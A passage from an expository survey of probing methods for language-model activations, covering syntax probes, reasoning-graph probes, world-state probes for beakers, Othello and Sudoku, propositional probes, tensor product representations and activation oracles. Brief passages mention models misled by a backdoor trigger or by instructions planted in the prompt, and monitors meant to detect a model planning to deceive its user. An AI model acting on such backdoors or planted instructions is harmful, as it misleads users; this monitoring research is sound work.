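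The Polar Probe, from 2024, extends the structural probe to predict the direction and type of each link (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*). It still uses the distance between two words' transformed activations to decide whether the words are linked. It also uses the angle of the difference between those activations, which can represent the type of relation. The difference between "actor" and "see" should then point in the direction for subjects, and the difference between "chef" and "see" in the direction for objects.

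Adding directions and relation types makes the correct tree much harder to guess. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees without labels. With directions and the 36 relation types of Universal Dependencies, a standard annotation scheme, it has over a billion.

### Sentences made of nonsense words

The meanings of the words in a sentence can suggest its tree. Anyone who sees "chef", "soup" and "stirred" in any order can guess that the chef did the stirring, and a probe could learn such patterns from its training sentences. Hewitt and Liang's control for dependency links doesn't suit a probe that can only output trees, so researchers have looked for other ways to test whether a probe relies on these patterns.

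Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built test sentences in the manner of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which uses invented words in ordinary English grammar. Their method had three steps:

1. Take pseudowords that look like English but mean nothing, and add regular endings, such as those for plurals and verb forms. This gave 1,361 word types.
2. In the test sentences of an English treebank, replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random pseudowords of the same grammatical form, where one is available. Words such as "the" and "because" stay in place.
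3. Train the probes on normal sentences and test them on both versions. The correct trees are identical.

A probe that relied only on syntax should do equally well on both. The researchers tested the structural probe, scored by DSpr, and the parser from the earlier comparison, scored by UUAS, on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They also used baselines with no information about the other words in the sentence. Some were probes on word vectors with position information. Two others ignored the words completely. One linked each word to the next, and the other used the most common links for sentences of the same length.

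All the probes did worse on the nonsense sentences. The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but it still beat the baselines on each one. On BERT, it still led a probe on fastText vectors with added positions by 20.4 points. The structural probe's lead over the most-common-links baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 on BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 on RoBERTa. On GPT-2, the structural probe's DSpr was 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

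Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning as well as syntax, and that researchers should not cite the probes' scores as evidence about syntax alone. They explicitly do not conclude that the models lack syntactic knowledge. They say that testing this would require training probes on nonsense sentences as well, which would take more pseudowords than they had.

The drop could also occur because pseudowords are unfamiliar to the language model, which may split them into odd tokens and represent the whole sentence less well. The probe could then score lower even if it never used meaning. Testing it on sentences of real words that make no sense together, such as Noam Chomsky's "colourless green ideas sleep furiously", would help separate the two explanations. The 20.4 points that remain for BERT are still good evidence that its activations carry information about sentence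 structure beyond word meaning and position.

### Long links and distracting nouns

More recently, Diego-Simón and colleagues studied which links the probes miss. They trained structural and Polar Probes on 11,827 English sentences, using layer 16 of BERT-large and of two text-generating models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They checked whether each correct link appeared in the predicted tree and related the result to the link's properties, instead of using one overall score.

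Accuracy fell as the two words got farther apart in the sentence, and it was also lower for links deep in the tree. At a depth of 10, the trained probes did no better than distances between the raw activations with no learned matrix. Accuracy depended little on how unexpected the words were to the language model. This is some evidence that the Jabberwocky drop was not simply due to surprising words, though an unexpected real word is very different from an invented one.

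Length and depth are often correlated in natural text, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences that varied them separately. Adding adverbs, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthens the link between subject and verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on this link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

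Even a short phrase between the subject and the verb can cause the probes to recover the wrong tree. In "the mouse by the cat moves", the subject is "mouse", but the noun next to the verb is "cat". The Polar Probe tended to link "moves" to both nouns instead of linking "by" to "cat", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones for such sentences. The problem was less severe in BERT, where the activation at each word can depend on later words.

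The Polar Probe also did better when the nouns differed in number, as in "the mouse by the cats moves", so that only one of them agreed with the verb. It made more errors when the verb did not agree with its subject. People make similar mistakes with agreement, but they easily understand sentences with a single phrase like "by the cats", so Diego-Simón and colleagues call the resemblance between the probe's errors and people's superficial.

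The paper suggests several causes for the probes' errors on long links. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which may have biased the probes toward short links. Alternatively, the models may represent long links nonlinearly or inaccurately. Training the probes on sentences with many long links would test the first explanation. Despite these errors, the probes were far more accurate overall than the raw activations or a baseline that used only the distance between words.

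### A score for each grammatical relation

An overall UUAS can hide large differences between types of link, because common and easy links dominate it. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, therefore calculated a separate score for each grammatical relation, which they call the undirected attachment score by label (UASL). If a test set has 200 links between verbs and their objects and the probe recovers 170, the UASL for objects is 85%. The probe is trained without the relation labels.

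The study mainly used BERT-base, which had almost matched BERT-large in Hewitt and Manning's work, and repeated the analysis on four other models with up to 6 billion parameters. The probe was best at links with a fairly fixed form, such as the one between "was" and "seen" in "was seen". It was worst at links between clauses, such as the one between "left" and "shouted" in "the actor left because the chef shouted". These two relations are about equally common in the data, so frequency does not explain the gap. The probe also recovered links between verbs and their objects more easily than links between verbs and their subjects.

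Across 42 relations, three properties predicted most of the differences:

predicted UASL = 1.045 − 0.252 × (mean log distance) − 0.082 × (diversity of heads) + 0.163 × (spread of log distance)

The formula explains about 74% of the variation when each relation is weighted by its number of links. With natural logarithms, doubling every distance lowers the predicted score by about 17 points. For the same mean distance, a wider spread raises the predicted score because the relation includes more short links.

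The diversity of heads measures how much the head words of a relation differ from each other. Ordinary entropy would treat "chef" and "cook" as completely different words, so Vigneaux and colleagues used a version that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ [Σ Z(x, y) p(y)]

Here p(x) is how often word x is the head, the inner sum runs over all head words y, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of their word vectors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If a relation has two equally common heads, H is 1 bit when their similarity is 0, 0.42 bits when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. Each extra bit of H lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependents, the words at the other end of the link, had no comparable effect.

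Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diverse heads as a limit on how abstractly language models represent syntax. If a model represented "subject of" as a general relation, the choice of verb should not matter. But the probe could also cause the effect. It uses one matrix for every relation, and its loss mostly reflects the common ones, so it may fit a relation with similar heads better than one with varied heads even if the model represents both equally well. Training a separate probe for each relation would help distinguish these explanations. The results also come from a single probe at each point in each model, and only from English, which has fairly strict word order.

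### Graphs of reasoning steps

A proof is often not a tree, because one conclusion can support several later ones. Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, adapted structural probes to directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which links have a direction and never form a cycle. Most of their examples come from ProofWriter, a dataset of simple facts and rules with known proofs. In one of them, the facts include "Fiona is cold", and the task is to decide whether Fiona is nice. The proof goes as follows:

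| Depth | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fiona is cold | given |
| 1 | Fiona is green | cold |
| 2 | Fiona is young | green |
| 3 | Fiona is smart | green and young |
| 4 | Fiona is red | smart |
| 5 | Fiona is nice | green and red |

"Fiona is green" is directly linked to "young", "smart" and "nice". Zhong and colleagues define the distance between two statements as the length of the longest path between them, so "green" and "nice" are four steps apart even though they are directly linked. Distance alone is therefore not enough to tell which statements are directly linked, and a minimum spanning tree would not recover the graph.

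They trained three probes, each with a single weight vector w. For each statement, they gave the model all the facts and rules, then the statement, and averaged the activations over the statement's tokens to get a vector z.

- The depth probe computes w·z. Training pushes this value higher for a statement that is one step deeper than another.
- The distance probe computes w·|z_u − z_v|, where the bars mean the absolute value of each coordinate.
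- The adjacency probe applies the same form of calculation to predict whether two statements have a direct link.

To rebuild the graph, they pointed each possible link from the shallower statement to the deeper one. They kept the most probable outgoing link of every statement except the last, and added any other links that passed thresholds for distance and adjacency.

Zhong and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3 models and repeated them on other families, including the 32-billion-parameter K2-Think. All three properties were easiest to predict in the middle layers. Scores improved with model size but levelled off at around 8 billion parameters, and extra training for reasoning made only a small difference. In one example from Qwen3-14B, the reconstruction at layer 22 contained five of the six correct links and few wrong ones.

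Much of the graph follows from depth alone. These are the shares of statement pairs in the test set with a direct link:

| Difference in depth | Pairs | With a direct link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 7.7% |

Someone who knew only the correct depths and linked every pair one step apart would get 90% precision and 82% recall on these pairs, for an F1 of 0.86. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that the models' reasoning is not purely sequential. Links that span more than one step matter most for that claim, but they make up only 18% of the total. Zhong and colleagues report adjacency scores for these links separately, but they rescaled each group between its own lowest-scoring and highest-scoring layers, so the results show where in the model the score peaks but not how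 high the peak is.

### Could the probes be reading the order of the text?

Zhong and colleagues compared their probes with three baselines. One gave the model each statement without the facts and rules, another replaced the activations with word-based features, and the third shuffled the labels. All three did much worse than the main probes, and the one with shuffled labels scored close to chance. The probes therefore need activations that combine the statement with the facts and rules.

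None of these baselines rules out text order as an explanation. Removing the facts and rules removes both their order and the information needed for reasoning. Word-based features do not record order, and shuffling the labels breaks their link to both order and the proof. A suitable control would keep the order but remove the reasoning, for example by training a classifier only on the position of each statement or of the rule that leads to it.

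In the main ProofWriter tests, order is a possible shortcut but not an obvious one. Every statement comes after all the facts and rules, so its position doesn't indicate its depth. In the Fiona example, the proof uses the fifth, sixth, seventh, second and first rules, so the order of the rules would be a poor guide to the proof. A simpler cue is whether the statement repeats a fact word for word, as "Fiona is cold" does and "Fiona is red" does not. A model can detect repeated text without working through a proof, and the baseline without the facts and rules removes this cue too.

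The set-up also limits what the probes can show about reasoning, because the model reads a statement that the researchers supply and does not have to derive it. High scores could mean that the model represents how many steps it would take to prove the statement, but they do not show that the model follows those steps when it answers a question.

Other tests used text that the model wrote while solving a problem, which is closer to actual reasoning. Text order is a much more serious concern here, because a written solution usually states a premise before the conclusion that depends on it, so a probe could predict depth fairly well from position alone. Shuffling labels among statements at similar positions, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did for reasoning tokens, would show how much of the probe's score comes from position.

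Zhong and colleagues also compared the probe scores with the models' answers. In the tests with supplied statements, scores averaged slightly higher on problems the model answered correctly, but the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. In the generated solutions, versions of Qwen3-4B whose graphs were easier to recover tended to answer more problems correctly, but a more capable model could do better on both measures without using the graph.

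Their causal test changes the activations of Qwen3-4B at layer 21 while the model is writing a solution. It slightly shifts the activations at the statements written so far, so that the three probes' predictions move closer to the correct graph. The model then recomputes the rest of its activations and continues writing. Because the shift is calculated from the correct graph, it may add information that the model had not computed. More correct answers after the shift would show that the activations can influence the answer, but not that the model normally uses the graph. The test also needs a comparison with random shifts of the same size, because any disturbance can alter what a model writes next.

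## How can a probe recover a described situation and who plays which part in it?

A probe can recover a simple situation by predicting a fixed list of facts, such as the contents of every beaker or the state of every square on a game board. This works when researchers know in advance which beakers or squares there will be. A story can introduce new people in new roles, so a probe for stories also has to identify who has which role.

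A situation includes facts that the sentences describing it don't state. If a chest holds only a key, "you pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty, although the sentence doesn't mention the chest. A tree probe could recover the sentence's syntax perfectly without recovering this fact.

### Beakers and rooms

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested whether activations in BART and T5 contain information about such consequences. Both models have an encoder that processes the whole input before the model writes anything, so its activation at each token can draw on later tokens, as in BERT.

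One of their datasets, Alchemy, describes the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict the next instruction, froze its encoder and trained a probe on it:

1. Write every possible fact as a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 2 red". Run it through the same encoder and average the activations to get a vector for the fact.
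2. For each beaker, average the activations over the words that described it at the start of the text.
3. Multiply this average by a learned matrix and choose the fact whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

The words in step 2 give only the beaker's initial contents. When the contents change, the probe can be right only if the activations at those words also carry information from the later instructions.

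The other dataset, TextWorld, comes from a text-based game about rooms and objects. There the probe labels each fact as true, false or unknown, since the player may not have looked everywhere. The table shows how often every fact about one item was correct, and how often every fact about the whole situation was correct, in per cent:

| Method | One beaker | All beakers | One object or pair | Whole game state |
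|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The probe on the untrained network does about as well as assuming nothing changed, probably because it can still identify the words of the initial description. Training the model adds about 11 points for single beakers. Most of this gain comes from pretraining, since T5 without fine-tuning scores almost as well.

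The score for all beakers is low because an error on any one beaker makes the whole answer wrong. If the errors were independent, a probe that is right about 75.5% of single beakers would get all seven right 0.755⁷ ≈ 14% of the time, which is close to the actual result. A probe can therefore be fairly good at single facts but still rarely recover a complete situation.

Li and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changes what the model writes. They took two texts with the same initial description. The first text ended with the first beaker being drained, and the other ended with the second being drained. They then replaced the first text's activations for the description of the second beaker with those from the other text. If these activations encode the beaker's current state, the model should treat both beakers as empty.

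T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time after the swap, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. This is good evidence that the models use some of the information, although the test used simple, automatically generated text.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, such as D3 followed by E3, with no description of the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) note in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that the model learned to predict legal next moves almost perfectly.

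Kenneth Li and colleagues recovered the board from the activations with nonlinear probes, but linear probes for black, white and empty did much worse. They then changed the activations until the nonlinear probe gave a different board. After this change, the model mostly predicted legal moves for the new board, even for some boards that no real game could produce.

In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the board is linearly decodable if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. A small calculation shows why this matters. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

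colour = m × t

where +1 is black and −1 is white. If the activations contain m and t as separate directions, a linear probe can only add them, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A linear probe for m needs just one direction. Nanda and colleagues also used these directions to change the model's predicted moves.

### Choosing what to probe for

The choice of labels also affects probing results for Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on step-by-step solutions. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles, yet linear probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or 3×3 box were perfect in the middle layers.

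Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model organises the Sudoku board by rows, columns and boxes instead of cells. But probes that predicted which digits could still go in each cell also scored perfectly in layers 4 to 6. So the low scores apply to the digits already filled in, not to everything about a cell.

These results fit together because the rules make one set of facts a linear function of the other. If row, column and box are each 1 when they already contain a digit and 0 when they do not, the digit can go in an empty cell exactly when

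−(row + column + box) > −0.5

No such formula gives the digit in a filled cell. If the three directions are perpendicular and equally long, the probe directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when the cells share one group (a row, column or box) and 2/3 when they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, which is good evidence that the model builds the options for each cell from facts about its row, column and box.

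### Changing the rules of the world

A probe that predicts the state of a game could have learned some of the rules from its own training labels. A control task with random answers is a poor test of this, because no rules connect the moves to a random board. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) proposes a better comparison for artificial worlds, using a structural causal model that describes exactly how hidden variables, such as a robot's position, produce the text. Researchers can then test whether a language model trained only on the text represents those variables.

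Knowing the rules also makes it possible to change them. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard introduced this kind of test for a language model trained on small programs that move a robot around a grid. The logic is as follows:

1. Train a probe to predict the robot's state from the model's activations.
2. Change what the instructions mean, but keep the programs and activations the same.
3. Calculate the robot's state under the new rules and train a new probe of the same kind to predict it.
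4. Compare the two scores.

A probe that only extracted the instructions from the activations and computed the state on its own should score about equally well under both sets of rules. If it scores clearly higher under the original rules, the language model has probably computed some of the state.

Suppose a robot starts facing north, and the new rules swap the meanings of "left" and "move". After "left, left", it faces south under the original rules but north under the new ones. After "left, left, move", it faces south under the original rules but west under the new ones. The direction under the original rules is south in both cases, so a probe given only that direction could not predict the direction under the new rules.

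Some rule changes don't work as controls. Swapping "left" and "right" would mirror the original path, so a probe could convert the model's representation of the original path into the new one, and both scores would be high. The new rules also have to be about as hard for a probe to learn as the original ones. *Latent Causal Probing* reports strong evidence from the grid world that language models can learn hidden variables, but researchers rarely have rules this exact for ordinary text.

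### Joining a name to its attribute

A label such as "square D3 is mine" already includes the location, so a board probe doesn't need to work out what belongs where. Probing a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." is harder because each person has to be matched to a job. Separate probes for each name and each job would give the same answers if Greg and Laura swapped jobs. Training a probe for every combination of name and job would solve this, but 100 names and 100 jobs would need 10,000 probes.

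Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, separated the detection of concepts from their binding:

1. Train a probe for each category, such as names or occupations. At each token, it predicts a value from that category or nothing.
2. Find a binding subspace, a small set of directions in which a name and its attribute have similar activations.
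3. Match each detected attribute to the name with the most similar activation in this subspace.
4. Output the result as a proposition, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

Suppose the binding subspace has two dimensions, with Greg at (1, 0), Laura at (0, 1) and "nurse" at (0.9, 0.1). The dot product of "nurse" with Greg is 0.9 and with Laura is 0.1, so the probe assigns the job to Greg. Because the probe matches names to jobs by dot product, the method doesn't need a label for every combination of name and job.

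Feng and colleagues found the subspace by testing how small changes to two activations affect whether the model treats a name and an attribute as linked. Binding depends on both activations together, so they used a second derivative, which measures how the effect of changing one activation depends on the other. They kept the directions with the largest joint effect.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They then tested cases in which the model's answers contradicted the text because of gender bias, a backdoor (a hidden trigger added in training) or instructions planted in the prompt. In these cases, the probes' propositions still matched the text.

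Feng and colleagues suggest that models often represent a situation correctly even when they answer incorrectly. The probe may instead do well because it detects only names, attributes and the links between them. A program that extracted these facts directly from the text would also be unaffected by a planted instruction. The probe's results therefore show that the correct links could be recovered from the activations, but not that the model had treated them as correct before giving a different answer.

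### Tensor product representations

Propositional probes find bindings by comparing activations at different tokens. A single activation can also store several bindings if it contains products of word vectors and role vectors. Paul Smolensky described this scheme, the tensor product representation (TPR), in 1990. In a TPR, the words are called fillers because they fill the roles.

The outer product f ⊗ r of a filler f and a role r is a table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is f_i × r_j. A TPR adds these tables for all the filler-role pairs:

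B = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …

Let "actor" be (1, 0) and "chef" be (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object be (0, 1). If the actor sees the chef, "actor" ⊗ subject puts a 1 in the top left corner, and "chef" ⊗ object puts a 1 in the bottom right. Swapping the roles gives the mirror image:

| | Actor sees chef: subject | Actor sees chef: object | Chef sees actor: subject | Chef sees actor: object |
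|---|---|---|---|---|
| actor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| chef | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table for "the actor will see the chef" is the identity matrix, so the two sentences have different representations. Adding only the word vectors gives (1, 1) for both sentences.

To find the subject, multiply the table by the subject vector (1, 0), which selects the subject column. For the first sentence this gives (1, 0), or "actor", and for the second it gives (0, 1), or "chef". This operation is called unbinding. The score for a particular word f in a particular role r is

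Σ f_i r_j B_ij

which is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and therefore a linear probe. Written row by row, the table for the first sentence is (1, 0, 0, 1), and the probe for "the actor is the subject" has weights (1, 0, 0, 0).

Role vectors don't have to be perpendicular, but if they aren't, unbinding needs vectors that differ from the role vectors. If the object vector were (1, 1), multiplying by (1, −1) would select the subject, because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Suitable unbinding vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

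Zhang and McCoy tested whether real activations fit this description. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", they learned the filler and role vectors along with a matrix W and a vector b, so that

h ≈ W vec(B) + b

where vec(B) is the table written as one long vector. This explained over 90% of the variation in activations for three models that turn a sentence into a single vector, and over 60% for three text-generating models.

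They then built linear probes from these learned parts without training the probes on labels. Each probe approximately reverses W, unbinds one role and compares the result with the filler vectors. The constructed probes performed about as well as probes trained separately for subject, verb and object. Activation swaps calculated from the TPR also had almost the same effect on the models as swaps of real activations.

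A good fit doesn't necessarily show that the model reuses one "actor" vector in different roles. In the swapping experiment, for instance, filler vectors had 128 dimensions and there were only 82 words, so every word vector could be linearly independent of the others. W could then assign unrelated directions to "actor as subject" and "actor as object", and the TPR would just be a list of separate directions.

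Leaving some word-role pairs out of training is a better test, because unrelated directions would not predict the missing pairs. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy found that the fit extended to such pairs. The result supports shared vectors, though only for simple sentences with three fixed slots.

### A tensor product probe for Othello

Lee and colleagues used the same idea to train a probe on the Othello model. Ordinary linear probes treat the 64 squares and three possible states as 192 unrelated directions. The TPR probe learns one vector r_s for each square, one vector f_c for each state and a linear map M from the activation h to a table B. Its score for state c on square s is

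r_s · (B f_c), with B = M(h)

Both types of probe were about 99% accurate, but the TPR probe had fewer parameters. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, it has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 parameters, compared with 192 × 512 = 98,304 for the separate linear probes.

The saving might only mean that the 192 directions are partly redundant. To test this, Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probes with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the best approximation with fewer dimensions. At about the same size as the TPR probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate. They needed about 50% more parameters than the TPR probe to reach 99%. This comparison favours the TPR probe, because the researchers trained it to predict the board, while SVD only approximates the weights of existing probes. Training a compressed linear probe from scratch would be fairer.

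A control with random vectors shows that a TPR probe's 99% accuracy isn't evidence that the model uses a TPR. Lee and colleagues gave each combination of square and state its own random vector, and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. These artificial activations had no shared vectors for squares or states, but a TPR probe was still 99% accurate on them.

The learned square vectors are better evidence of shared structure. For the real model, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. How far apart two squares were in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. Nobody gave the probe the layout of the board, so at least some of this structure must come from the model.

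Lee and colleagues also used both types of probe to intervene on the model. They changed the state of one or more squares in the activations and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. The predictions had almost no errors, though the researchers tried many intervention strengths for each test board, which makes success more likely. They say explicitly that they are not claiming the model itself computes tensor products.

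### Do models keep the whole situation?

The Othello model has to predict all legal moves after every turn, so tracking the complete board is useful. Predicting the next word in most texts requires tracking much less. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts about seven boxes. Each text describes the boxes' contents, gives instructions to add, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

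Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the activation at the final "the". Global probes predicted which box each object was in, if any. Local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the final sentence. In CodeLlama-13B, the local probes were nearly 90% accurate on objects mentioned in the text, where guessing would give about 50%. The global probes stayed below 30%, where guessing would give about 12%.

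Tang and colleagues also probed the full stop before the question, in case the model had discarded the other boxes after reading the question, but the results were no better than at the final word. They also could not decode a box's updated contents from the instructions that changed them. They conclude that the model gathers information about one box when the question makes it relevant, instead of updating a complete picture of the boxes as it reads. A nonlinear probe, or one that combined many tokens, might still recover more.

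The beaker results are consistent with this because BART and T5 could include information from later instructions in the activations at a beaker's original description, while CodeLlama's activations draw only on the current token and earlier ones.

The way these models handle removals causes predictable mistakes. Tang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it or had never been there. The probes detected removal at both the object's name and the box number. But erasing the probe's directions made the model name the removed object again only when done at the object's name. The model seemed to mark the object as gone from every box, whichever one the instruction mentioned.

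This suggested three new tests. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out an object that was still in the box:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction removes the object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and an instruction removes it from the other box | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the object, and a later one puts it in a box again | 62% | 1% |

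The larger model does better and handles the third case almost perfectly. Probing only at the box number would have made it look as if both models track removals box by box.

### A grid of people and relations

A model can store the parts of a situation at different tokens, even if no single activation holds the whole situation. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts in which each person has several attributes. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They gave each attribute two numbers, one for the order of the person and one for the order of the relation. "Berlin" is (2, 2) because it belongs to the second person and the second relation.

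A linear regression could predict both numbers from the activation at the attribute, using only two to five dimensions. In the two most important dimensions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one direction for people and another for relations. Dai and colleagues found this pattern in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When they shifted an activation towards the next cell of the grid, the model became more likely to give the answer from that cell. Comparable changes in random directions had little effect on accuracy.

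To test whether the person and relation numbers simply reflect position in the text, Dai and colleagues reordered the attributes of the second and third people but kept the original numbers. A regression trained on one version still worked well on the other, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect prediction). Position is therefore an unlikely explanation for the relation number. The test is weaker for the person number, because the second person's attributes still come after the first person's.

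The grid's location varies by subject, such as cities or occupations. Dai and colleagues report that a regression for one subject works on another after they shift the activations. But their formula uses a separate shift for each cell, so applying it requires knowing the numbers that the regression is meant to predict. A single shift that worked for all cells would be better evidence of a common grid.

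Dai and colleagues also applied their method to a gender-bias test from the work on propositional probes. In one text, the nurse lives in Singapore and the person living in Singapore is male. The regression identified the right person for each gender 95% of the time when the text matched stereotypes and 94% when it contradicted them. These figures are higher than the published averages for propositional probes, but Dai and colleagues didn't compare the methods on extracting propositions in general.

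Together, the box and grid results suggest that models label pieces of information where they occur and combine them when needed. But the grid study used facts that never changed, so it doesn't show what would happen to the labels after an instruction such as "remove the hat".

### Concepts that the model can put into words

Some methods for monitoring models use only the part of an activation that corresponds to words. For each word in the vocabulary, researchers calculate a direction that tends to make the model more likely to output that word. They describe an activation as a combination of the few directions that best explain it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calls the space of these combinations a workspace, but leaves open whether it contains bindings, which specify who plays which part in a situation.

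Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this with pairs such as doctor and nurse. Their sentences varied who acted on whom, who came first and the grammatical construction, so word order alone did not give away the role. They trained linear probes to predict whether a given person was the one acting. These are the accuracies at the end of the sentence, where guessing would give 0.50:

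| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Activation without the workspace part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Workspace part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

A probe can decode the roles almost perfectly, but the workspace part carries no more information about them than a random subspace with equally few dimensions. A monitor that used only this part could detect the concepts "model", "user" and "deceive" without being able to tell who plans to deceive whom.

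A probe trained on some pairs of people failed on new pairs at the end of the sentence, even with the full activation. A TPR helps to explain this. Swapping the roles of the doctor and the nurse changes the representation by

(f_doctor − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient)

where the agent acts and the patient is acted on. For a driver and a passenger, the first bracket is different, so the change can point in a different direction. A probe can therefore be accurate for each pair without finding a general direction for "agent". This explains a failure to transfer, but not why the accuracy fell to about 0.28, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute that to the way they set up the test. At the person's name, the full activation transferred slightly better than chance, with accuracies of 0.59 to 0.64.

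One intervention complicates the conclusion that the workspace contains only a bag of concepts. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active workspace directions at the person's name in Gemma-3-27B-IT, its accuracy on role questions fell from 0.990 to 0.740. Removing random directions caused almost no damage specific to role answers. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell on both role and comparison questions, so it is unclear whether the damage was specific to roles. Qwen3.6-27B showed little change.

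The researchers also tried to alter the binding by shifting activations along a role direction, but this had no more effect than shifting them along control directions. This result is weak evidence, because such edits failed a separate check of whether they were strong enough in all three models.

### Propositions listed in advance

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls for methods of thought logging, which would record what an AI system believes, wants or considers likely over time. Like Belinkov, he objects that probes find only what researchers have specified beforehand, so they could miss an important thought that nobody expected.

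The objection applies most directly to probes with one label per fact, such as those for Othello squares. Propositional probes are more flexible because they can combine a name and a job that never occurred together in training. But researchers still have to choose the categories and their possible values, so a probe trained on names, countries and jobs cannot output that Greg resents Laura.

Chalmers also distinguishes a proposition from a system's attitude towards it. A model could accept that Greg is a nurse, suppose it for the sake of argument, or represent it as a story character's false belief. A probe that outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) in all three cases has recovered the proposition but not the attitude. Training the probe on texts that present the proposition in each of these ways, with separate labels, could help it distinguish the attitudes, but only those the researchers had thought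 to include.

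## What can be trusted when a probe answers in sentences?

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Nobody has to list the possible answers in advance, so a user could ask how Laura feels about Greg and get a sentence back. But while a linear probe has a few thousand weights, an oracle has billions, which already encode a great deal about language and the world. This means it can often produce a plausible answer without using the activations.

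### How an activation oracle works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the basic design in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about activations, using questions about a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions that set its behaviour. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training data and tested the result on very different tasks. Their method works as follows:

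1. Run the target model on a text and store its activations from one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle, a copy of the same model, with the layer number, one placeholder token per activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each stored activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer in the usual way.

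Step 3 rescales each stored activation v to the length of the oracle's activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

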